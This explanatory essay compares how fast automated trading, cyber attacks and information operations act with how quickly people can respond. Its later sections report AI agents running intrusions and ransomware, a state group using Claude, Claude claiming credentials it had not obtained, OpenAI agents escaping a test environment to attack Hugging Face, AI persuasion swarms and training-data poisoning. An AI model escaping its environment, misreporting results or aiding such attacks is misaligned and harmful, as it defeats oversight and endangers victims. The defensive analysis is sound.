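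Duffy believed that the pause had helped the recovery, and the contrast with individual shares supports him. But he was defending his own exchange, and he said himself that buyers had started to return when the price reached its lowest point, apparently just before the pause took effect. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to notice a problem, work out what it is and choose a response, but it gives programs plenty of time to send new orders, and the pause stops one stop order from setting off the next.

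### The dispute over what caused the crash

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators published their final report on 30 September, nearly five months after a crash that had lasted minutes. They blamed the large sale, which had hit a market already short of buyers. Duffy had testified in May that the exchange's preliminary review found no futures trading that had contributed to the fall in shares. Even after the final report, Chilton saw "no one culprit".

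Others disputed how the sale had worked. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had never placed orders that would execute immediately, but two academics, Menkveld and Yueshen, found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he did not intend to have filled.

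Conclusions about high-frequency traders changed even between versions of the same paper. In a draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. By May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues were writing that they had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The more restrained published version reports that the second-by-second relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three days before it, while the relationship changed for slower market makers.

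This finding does not rule out that the fast firms contributed, because programs can contribute to a disaster while behaving normally. It fits Caton's worry about emergent behaviour better than it fits the idea that a machine malfunctioned. The paper and the official report are not independent, though, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

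### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had far more time to intervene and still failed. On 1 August 2012, a software fault ran for about 45 minutes while its staff tried to fix it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

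Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders to the market until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

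When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled the orders because it lacked its counter. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

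Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account at the opening, so they did not need to examine 1,500 trades a second, which nobody can do. The account had a $2 million limit, but going over it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen showed no limits, sounded no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Positions from several sources went into the same account, so staff could not quickly tell which system was producing them.

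They had also missed an earlier warning. Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, apparently because they suspected it was causing the problem. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

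Detection (D) took little of the time in the condition D + U + C + A ≤ W, and understanding (U) took most of it. Knight's staff then misdiagnosed the fault and made a choice that increased the losses. They could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis by disconnecting the router from the market at 9:35 and looking for the fault afterwards, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one.

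Stopping the fault at any point while it ran would also have limited Knight's losses. They averaged about $10 million a minute, so if they built up evenly, stopping after ten minutes would have saved more than three quarters of the money. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards.

### How far markets resemble conflict

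Markets support part of the argument about machine conflict. Firms spend heavily to remove delay because a faster rival would otherwise take the profit, and the advantage of speed is measurable. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices tended to rise in the next. One explanation is that their programs reach out-of-date offers before slower traders can withdraw them. The fund's selling algorithm and Power Peg also caused damage much as Wiener's bottle factory did, by carrying out instructions in circumstances their owners had not foreseen.

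The futures exchange could pause everyone at once because all E-mini trading takes place on its system. Shares trade on several exchanges, and Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading on 6 May, orders moved to markets with fewer buyers and some prices fell further. Two armies in a conflict would have a harder problem because no one can pause them both, and if one side suspended its programs for five seconds, the other could attack unopposed during that time.

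Traders also accept shared rules, partly because they need the market to open again the next day. By 2010, more than 10,000 automated trading systems had registered with Duffy's exchange group, which could then monitor each one. Intruders, by contrast, do not register their systems, and an enemy may want the other side's systems to collapse.

Investigators of the flash crash had a complete list of futures trades, including the buyer's and seller's account numbers, and they still could not agree on the cause. After a cyber attack, each side typically has only its own records, and the attacker may have deleted or forged some of them. The people deciding how to respond may therefore take longer to understand what happened, or blame the wrong country.

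Cancelling trades repaired much of the damage to investors in 2010, but this remedy is not always available. The futures exchange cancelled none of its trades from 6 May, Knight had to bear its losses, and nobody can cancel a missile strike in a war.

These differences suggest that automated conflict would be harder to stop than a market crash, though it would not necessarily be as fast. A trading program only has to send a standard message to an exchange built to receive it, whereas an intruder has to find a way into an unfamiliar network and work out what is there. The programs at Knight and in the flash crash also followed narrow, fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about agents that choose their own next steps.

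## How fast are automated cyber operations, and which parts are still slow?

A cyber operation can be very fast at one stage and very slow at another. The attacker first has to find a flaw in the target's software, or some other weakness such as a guessable password. They then need an exploit, which is the code or input that turns the flaw into access. Next they enter the network, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and produce an effect there, such as stealing data or causing a blackout. Most figures quoted for "machine speed" come from the movement stage, where programs were already faster than people more than twenty years ago.

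### Worms that spread without AI

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the internet's vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, gives its doubling time as 8.5 seconds. The doubling time of Code Red, a 2001 worm, was 37 minutes.

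Slammer was fast because it was simple. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each machine it contacted, so delays on the network held it back. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that needed no answer, and an infected computer could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. It picked addresses at random. While most vulnerable machines are still uninfected, the doubling time of a worm like this is roughly

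**T = (ln 2 × A) / (s × N)**

where *A* is the number of possible addresses (about 4.3 billion on the internet of 2003), *s* is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, and *N* is the number of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues put *s* at about 4,000 on average in the early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, *T* comes to about 10 seconds, close to the 8.5 they measured. After about three minutes the copies were competing with one another for bandwidth, and growth slowed.

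In one minute, the industry's target for detecting an intrusion, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled seven times. People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. The blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could contain such a worm.

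Slammer carried no code to destroy or steal anything. It caused cancelled flights and failed cash machines by flooding networks with traffic, and people could undo most of the disruption. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. The owners of the infected machines therefore had about six months to prevent the infection, although there were only minutes to stop it once it began.

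In theory, a worm could be much faster still. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* reproduces the abstract of a 2004 paper by four of the Slammer researchers, who simulated a worm that reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs longer than that to see that she is in checkmate. But the simulated worm starts with a list of every vulnerable machine, which someone would have to compile first.

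NotPetya, in June 2017, combined slow preparation with a fast and destructive spread. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, broke into the servers that sent out updates for a Ukrainian accounting program. They had access for weeks before they used it to distribute the worm. Inside each network, NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched that March and through passwords it collected along the way. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It scrambled data with no practical way to recover it, so victims could not just clean their machines as Slammer's victims had. The shipping company Maersk spent about ten days rebuilding its network. Staff at these companies could not have reacted in time to stop NotPetya, although many of the companies could have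 installed the patch in the three months before.

### From a flaw to a break-in

Attackers now often turn a flaw into an exploit within a day. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarises Microsoft's annual report on digital threats, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw "in the wild" to a working exploit at well below 24 hours. The security firm Fortinet told Business Standard that attacks often begin 24 to 48 hours after a flaw becomes public. The two intervals begin at different events, so comparing them doesn't show whether attackers sped up.

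Defenders are usually slower at this stage. Business Standard also reports that Qualys, another security firm, found attackers exploiting 46 of 52 flaws before organisations had finished installing the updates. In half the cases the attacks began before the software's developers had disclosed the flaw, so defenders had no patch to install. Qualys presumably chose flaws that were known to interest attackers, so the proportion is weak evidence about flaws in general.

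Most flaws never matter to a particular organisation, but someone has to work out which ones do. Microsoft expects a record of about 72,000 catalogued flaws in 2026, or nearly 200 a day. It also expects that for several years attackers and researchers will find flaws faster than organisations repair them, so the number of known, unrepaired flaws will grow. Like the bank with its odd logins, an organisation can fall behind even if it has two weeks to install each patch.

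Both attackers and defenders use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, security firms used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. After the flaws were disclosed on 21 October 2026, the web security company Cloudflare saw hacking attempts rise into the millions. It is unclear whether these attackers also used AI, and they may not have needed it.

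Attackers sometimes have to wait for a person to let them in. Phishing, in which a deceptive message persuades someone to open a file or give up a password, started 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. A language model can write a thousand personalized messages in the time a criminal once needed to write one, but the break-in begins only when an employee acts on one.

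Attackers can compromise internet-facing machines without any such action by the owners. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), an Italian news agency's article on the same report, gives an average of about 5.3 hours for attackers to find and compromise exposed cloud systems. Microsoft (2026), on its own page for the report, describes this measure as the average time before exposed systems "were attacked", which is a weaker claim because many attacks fail.

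Most attacks begin through familiar routes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review in November 2026, and ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. The NCSC's evidence therefore supports the claim that AI makes known methods faster and cheaper, but it does not yet support the idea that attacks are becoming too strange for people to understand.

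### Breakout times and what they measure

The most commonly cited evidence that attackers are speeding up is CrowdStrike's average breakout time. Business Standard, like many other outlets, reports that it fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025. The 98-minute figure comes from CrowdStrike's 2022 report. Starting the comparison in 2021 leaves out an even larger earlier fall, which TechTarget (2021) reported.

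| Period | Average breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 hours 37 minutes | TechTarget |
| Year to June 2021 | 1 hour 32 minutes | TechTarget |
| 2021 | 1 hour 38 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Year to June 2022 | 1 hour 24 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| 2024 | about 48 minutes | Calculated from CrowdStrike's 65% increase in speed |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |

The average fell by about two thirds between 2020 and 2021, before criminals had AI agents, and by about 70% over the next four years. So AI cannot explain the first fall and may explain only part of the second. CrowdStrike links the latest fall to AI, but its announcement does not compare intrusions that used AI with intrusions that didn't.

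The average may also be unrepresentative of attacks in general. It covers only criminals and leaves out spies, who may stay on one machine for weeks to avoid notice. It also excludes intruders who never leave the first machine, because they have no breakout time. CrowdStrike can measure only the intrusions it detects, and hasty intruders are probably easier to detect than patient ones. The announcement gives no sample size. The company also sells faster detection and response, so it benefits if people conclude that defenders are too slow. The figures could still be correct, and a fall from hours to minutes is probably too large for sampling alone to explain.

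The average can also be much longer than the time defenders usually have. If nine intruders break out after 5 minutes and one after 4 hours, the average is about 29 minutes. A team that responds in 20 minutes would beat that average but still be too late in nine cases out of ten.

The 27-second record for breakout time measures how long an intruder took to move from one system to another after breaking into the network. It doesn't include the break-in or any preparation for it, although Business Standard describes it as the time hackers took "to break into a network and move from one system to another". An intruder who arrives with a stolen administrator's password and a prepared script could probably move as quickly without any AI.

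News reports of Microsoft's findings also differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time needed for data theft, the search for passwords and movement between machines from "days to minutes". Adnkronos says the time fell from days to a few seconds, a large difference for a defender. Microsoft probably wrote "minutes", because The Straits Times also gives that figure and Infosecurity Magazine puts the phrase in quotation marks.

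### Agents are slower than scripts

A script runs a fixed list of commands and may need only milliseconds for each. An AI agent has to read the result of one step, work out what it means and write the next command, so each of its steps takes far longer.

An attack in late June 2026 left unusually exact timings. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark, director of threat research at the security firm Sysdig, describes an agent that broke into an internet-facing server, moved on to a company's database server, encrypted the settings stored there and demanded a ransom. In one sequence the agent created an account, failed to log in to it, tested two possible causes, rebuilt the account and logged in. These steps came 12, 12, 19 and 11 seconds apart, so the agent rebuilt the account 31 seconds after the failed login. Few people could read an error, diagnose it and write a working fix that quickly, though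 Slammer's infections would have doubled more than three times in that time.

Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code in the operation. At an average of 13.5 seconds each, 600 steps in a row would take two and a quarter hours. The security team in the earlier example needed 40 minutes in total, so it could stop such an agent well before the end if it noticed one of the early steps.

It is unclear how much of this the agent did alone. Clark calls it an extortion operation that a language model ran from end to end. He has fairly good evidence that a model carried out the individual steps, because the code was full of comments explaining its purpose, as code from language models often is, and each correction fitted the particular error. But he could not see the agent's instructions, and he does not know where it got the database password. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented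 case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports that the agent did not carry out every step. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, cites a colleague at the security firm Expel who points out that a person, apparently not a skilled one, still directed it.

Attackers can make up for slow steps by running many copies of an agent. If *k* agents each take τ seconds per step, together they complete *k*/τ steps per second. A hundred agents at JADEPUFFER's pace would produce about seven actions a second, or one every 135 milliseconds. An analyst could keep up with any one of these agents, but nobody could keep up with all of them. But the copies will often be in different companies' networks, so each victim has only one slow intruder to deal with. An executive at the Indian technology firm RAH Infotech told Business Standard that the immediate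 threat was "one operator supervising multiple AI agents across many targets".

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a campaign in November 2025 that worked much like this. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. They approved the move from scanning a target to exploiting it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take.

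Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. They also approved the most important decisions themselves, and each approval took time. Outsiders could verify little of this account because Anthropic published few technical details.

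A later case suggests how much time an agent can save over a whole intrusion. The Straits Times reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, responded to an attack in which one person used an advanced AI system to breach a company's network in under 10 hours. Palo Alto Networks estimated that several human attackers would have needed about two weeks. Two calendar weeks is about 34 times as long as 10 hours. If the estimate means ten eight-hour working days, the ratio is only 8, and the rest of the gain comes from the AI system running outside working hours.

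Agents can be much slower than the Slammer worm. Business Standard describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, in which an agent built on a freely available model took control of nearly 70% of a virtual company's computers and servers in about a week. Slammer reached a larger share of its targets worldwide in ten minutes. However, Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw, whereas the agent looked for weaknesses and planned its own attacks as it went. A worm can spread quickly only if somebody has already found the right flaw. The agent does part of that slower work itself, which may matter more than spreading faster.

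### The case against machine speed

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer made the best-known argument that cyber operations are slower and weaker than they look. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argued that an attacker has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed refers to how long the whole operation takes, including preparation. Intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how far the attacker can decide what happens, where and when.

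An attacker who wants more speed, control or damage normally has to give up some of the other two, because the attacker works in secret inside a system that someone else designed and can change at any time. Learning how that system behaves takes time, and an attacker who hurries has less control over the effects. Causing more damage usually requires access to more machines or more sensitive ones, which takes longer to get and gives the victim more chances to notice.

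Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They controlled the attack quite precisely, but they had been in the power companies' networks for at least six months, and workers restored power by hand within hours. NotPetya did vastly more damage with far less control. It was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies in Europe and the United States, and some in Russia.

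JADEPUFFER fits the pattern on a smaller scale. The attack was fast and destructive, but nobody seems to have had much control over it. The agent encrypted the victim's data with a key that it displayed once and never stored or sent anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is also a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data.

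An attacker's slow preparation helps the defender only if the defender notices it. Victims cannot see an attacker studying software in an office abroad. They have a chance to intervene when the attacker spends months inside their own network, but the Ukrainian power companies failed to find the intruders in half a year. Once the hackers began opening circuit breakers, the operators had only minutes to respond.

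AI agents have also been unreliable in the later stages of an attack. Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singaporean security firm, tested ten advanced models and published the results in August 2026. All ten broke into the test system, a step the firm called a "trivial task", but at least half had trouble stealing login details and moving between systems consistently. An operation that stops after the break-in still creates work for the defenders, but it does much less harm.

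AI attackers are also vulnerable to decoys, such as a fake password file left on a server. No employee has a reason to open the file, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Research that the security firm Horizon3 published in June 2026 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some of the most advanced models fell for them more than 90% of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, suggested that models learn from public material on security and so look for the kinds of files it describes.

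Decoys partly remove the advantage of running many copies of an agent. If each agent independently has a 78.5% chance of setting off an alarm, three agents in one network have only a 1% chance of all going unnoticed. But if a hundred agents each attack a separate network, about 21 victims would get no warning. Copies of one model probably trigger the same decoys, so their chances are unlikely to be fully independent.

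Antani, who has a product to sell, claimed that well-placed deception could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". This is too strong, and he conceded that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy. A decoy also shortens only the time needed to detect an attack. If the alarm goes to an analyst who is asleep, the agent can keep working until morning, so defenders who rely on decoys may also want software that isolates the affected machine automatically. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* mentions another sign of an AI attacker, the bursts of activity that agents can leave as they test one thing after another.

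### Limits that 2026 results have weakened

Of the limits on automated attacks, unreliability over many steps has eased the most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed them too.

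Small improvements in reliability at each step can turn an agent that usually fails at a long chain of steps into one that usually succeeds, perhaps within a single generation of models. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*³². The model's success rate of three in ten corresponds to a *p* of about 96%. If *p* rose to 99%, the model would complete the chain 72% of the time.

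The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack alone, but it does little to show that one could do so against a company that was watching for it. The Ensign tests also give reason for doubt, since many advanced models still struggled with the later stages that August. However, the best models' abilities will soon be widely available. Microsoft found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed ones by only seven months at organising an attack.

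Agents have shortened the preparation that consists of studying software. They can look for flaws, write exploits and search an unfamiliar network for passwords, which seems to have cut two weeks' work to less than a day in the Palo Alto Networks case. This weakens Maschmeyer's argument, since fast operations were hard to control partly because people needed time to learn an unfamiliar system. Agents do not shorten preparation that depends on outside events, such as a supplier releasing its next update or a government deciding to cause a blackout.

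There is little sign that attackers have gained more control. JADEPUFFER lost its own key, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which their developers had not intended. A faster agent can make more of these mistakes before anyone corrects it. A criminal who attacks hundreds of small firms may not mind these errors, but a government that wants to disable one radar station without starting a war presumably would, so it has a good reason to keep people supervising the operation even if they slow it down.

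Decoys still worked against the most advanced models that Horizon3 tested in June. They may not keep working, because developers could train models to be suspicious of files that are too easy to find. People fell for the decoys less than half as often as the models did, which shows that the skill can be learned.

People still make most of the important decisions in real attacks. Microsoft found that in the majority of campaigns it observed, people chose the targets, made the operational decisions and carried out the most complex intrusions. It had seen only a small number of AI-orchestrated intrusions resembling JADEPUFFER. Infosecurity Magazine's summary, however, gives the impression that sophisticated attackers' campaigns need little intervention from their operators. Both can be true if a few leading groups are well ahead of the rest. Microsoft expects the remaining limits to fade soon.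 The NCSC thinks AI-powered malware will probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Human defenders still have days or weeks to install a patch before most attacks, and often minutes or hours to stop an agent that is exploring a network. Once a prepared program starts to spread, they have almost no time. Kott's argument for software defenders on the battlefield is strongest for this last stage, where it has been strong since Slammer.

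## Can automated information operations outrun the people who must respond?

An information operation is an organised attempt to change what an audience believes or does by showing it selected information. The information may be false, or true but misleading, and the operators often hide their identity. A cyber attack can be one step in the operation, as when an intruder takes over a news agency's account to publish a false story.

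Automated information operations can target people or other programs. Writing a million posts in a second does not make people respond faster, because they still have to notice a post, read it and decide what to make of it. But a program that scans the news for certain words and trades on them can act before anyone has judged whether the news is true. False reports in 2013 and 2025 show how this can happen. Both moved US share prices within minutes, although the part that programs played is less clear than many accounts suggest.

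### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account to claim that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) puts the tweet at 1:07:50 p.m. New York time. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 143 points, or 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). A press report reproduced in wwondering's blog post *Tweeting triggers turmoil* (2013) puts the low at 1:10 and the full recovery at 1:17. The companies in the broader S&P 500 index were worth $136.5 billion less for a few minutes, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*.

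AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets (ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) gives both times). *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of research, notes that within 60 seconds several users were already asking whether the story was true or the account hacked.

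Experts disagreed about whether a program or a person sold first. Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex told Gandel that high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Since most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, he thought people had made the first trades and programs then joined in. The timing is consistent with this, because an ordinary reader can read a dozen words in about three seconds. However, Rogow (2013) reports in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a program searching for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" set off the selling. A program could also take 15 seconds if, for example, it waited for other accounts to repeat the story.

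Regulators had not identified the firm responsible when Rogow wrote, and the firms involved keep their algorithms secret. According to a University at Buffalo (2015) article on a study of the case, "nobody knows for sure" what caused the crash. In both accounts, programs that follow price movements made the fall faster and deeper. Hunsader estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in the flash crash of 2010.

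Some automated traders avoided the crash because their programs also checked where tweets came from and whether other verified sources confirmed the story, and stopped trading when none did. A program can therefore react in milliseconds without acting on every unconfirmed report, although its owner may lose money by waiting when the news is true. *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms* (Karppi, 2015) describes such a case from April 2015, when a tweet revealed Twitter's earnings early and the company's shares plunged six seconds later.

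### The false tariff headline of 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, US share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30, a Fox News presenter asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. More than an hour and a half later, a headline on X claimed Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

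The table draws mainly on Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false headlines* (2025), with additions from NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) and NBC News.

| Time in New York | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb | Czopek |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small X account, posts the headline | Czopek |
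| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange | NPR |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers, repeats the headline | Czopek |
| 10:14 | The television channel CNBC mentions it, while the website ForexLive warns that its source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim | NBC News |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House has called it "fake news" | Czopek |
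| 10:38 | A White House account denies it on X | Czopek |

The first denial of the false report of a tariff pause came 22 minutes after the first known post. By then the market had swung by $2.4 trillion, between 10:08 and 10:18, according to figures NPR cites. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes the whole episode as an 8% swing in about half an hour.

The rising prices helped people believe the headline. CNBC's presenters brought it up to explain the rally. The owners of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they had judged it credible "given the market movement". Hammer Capital said it had only been repeating what the market was reacting to. Each of them treated the rally as evidence for the rumour, and probably gave others a reason to buy by repeating it.

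Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, attributes the market swing to headlines that set off high-frequency trading. NBC News notes that many investors use software that reads headlines for signals to buy or sell. Neither account identifies the trades, though, and prices began to climb two minutes before the first known post on X. The headline may have circulated privately among traders first, as Hammer Capital claimed, but nobody has traced where it began or shown that anyone invented it deliberately. Presenters and journalists did spread it, repeating a claim they had not confirmed.

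Once people knew that the news was false, the market recovered in 2013 and fell back in 2025, but traders who had sold at the 2013 low or bought at the 2025 high did not get their money back. For a trader who sold at the bottom in 2013, the intervention window was a little over two minutes, so AP's correction could easily have come too late.

### Coordinated AI personas

An operation aimed at people may depend more on sustained effort than on speed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could sustain that effort. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

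Suppose an operator wants the residents of a town to distrust its election officials. A hundred invented residents join local groups and spend months talking about football and roadworks. Then a few mention a problem with postal votes, each in different words. Another objects but is persuaded after some discussion. To a real resident, several neighbours seem to have reached the same view independently, and people often give more weight to their peers' opinions than to evidence. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they posted similar messages at similar times. Personas with their own vocabulary and habits would have fewer similarities for a detector to find.

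Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments, comparing two versions of a message and spreading the more successful one "at machine speed". The operator can write the versions that quickly, but has to wait for people to respond to them. A common rule of thumb gives the number of views each version needs as

**n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²**

where *p* is the share of viewers who respond and *d* is the difference the operator wants to detect. If about 5% of viewers respond and one version does better by half a percentage point, each version needs about 30,000 views. A million such experiments would need some 60 billion views, which no swarm could get from real people in an afternoon. When one version does twice as well as the other, several hundred views are enough, so a swarm could find its most obvious mistakes quickly and would then improve more slowly.

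Operations aimed at programs can be slow too. Schroeder and colleagues discuss the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that it mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. A false story planted this way enters a model only when the developer next trains that model, which may be months later. If the story gets in, the model could repeat it to people who have never seen the websites.

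Much of the article is projection, as its authors acknowledge. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still calls such swarms a plausible near-future escalation and describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

### How well AI persuades people in conversation

There is better evidence about what one AI system can do in one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.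 The median persuasive conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Some of the debaters returned for coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, but still did 4.1 points worse than it.

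The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It could therefore make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

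Speed helps an AI system persuade a person, but the person still needs time to read its replies. Six replies of 294 words each would take an ordinary reader about eight minutes. An operator can hold a million conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could do, but still needs a million people willing to spend that time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and note that conversations of this length are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

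In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

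### How long corrections take

Volunteers on X correct misleading posts by writing Community Notes, short explanations that appear under a post once enough other volunteers rate them helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear. By then the post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

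If new views tail off at a steady rate, the share of the audience still to come *t* hours after a post is about

**0.2^(t/15)**

A note that appears after 15 hours can reach the last 20% of readers. One that appears after six hours could reach 53%, and one that appears after six minutes could reach almost all of them.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first reply disputing a misleading post came after a median of about six minutes, while volunteers took a median of 9.7 hours to write the first Community Note. However, a single objection is a poor sign that a post is false, because 79% of a comparison group of 100 posts that had attracted neither notes nor requests for them also received a fact-checking reply within two hours.

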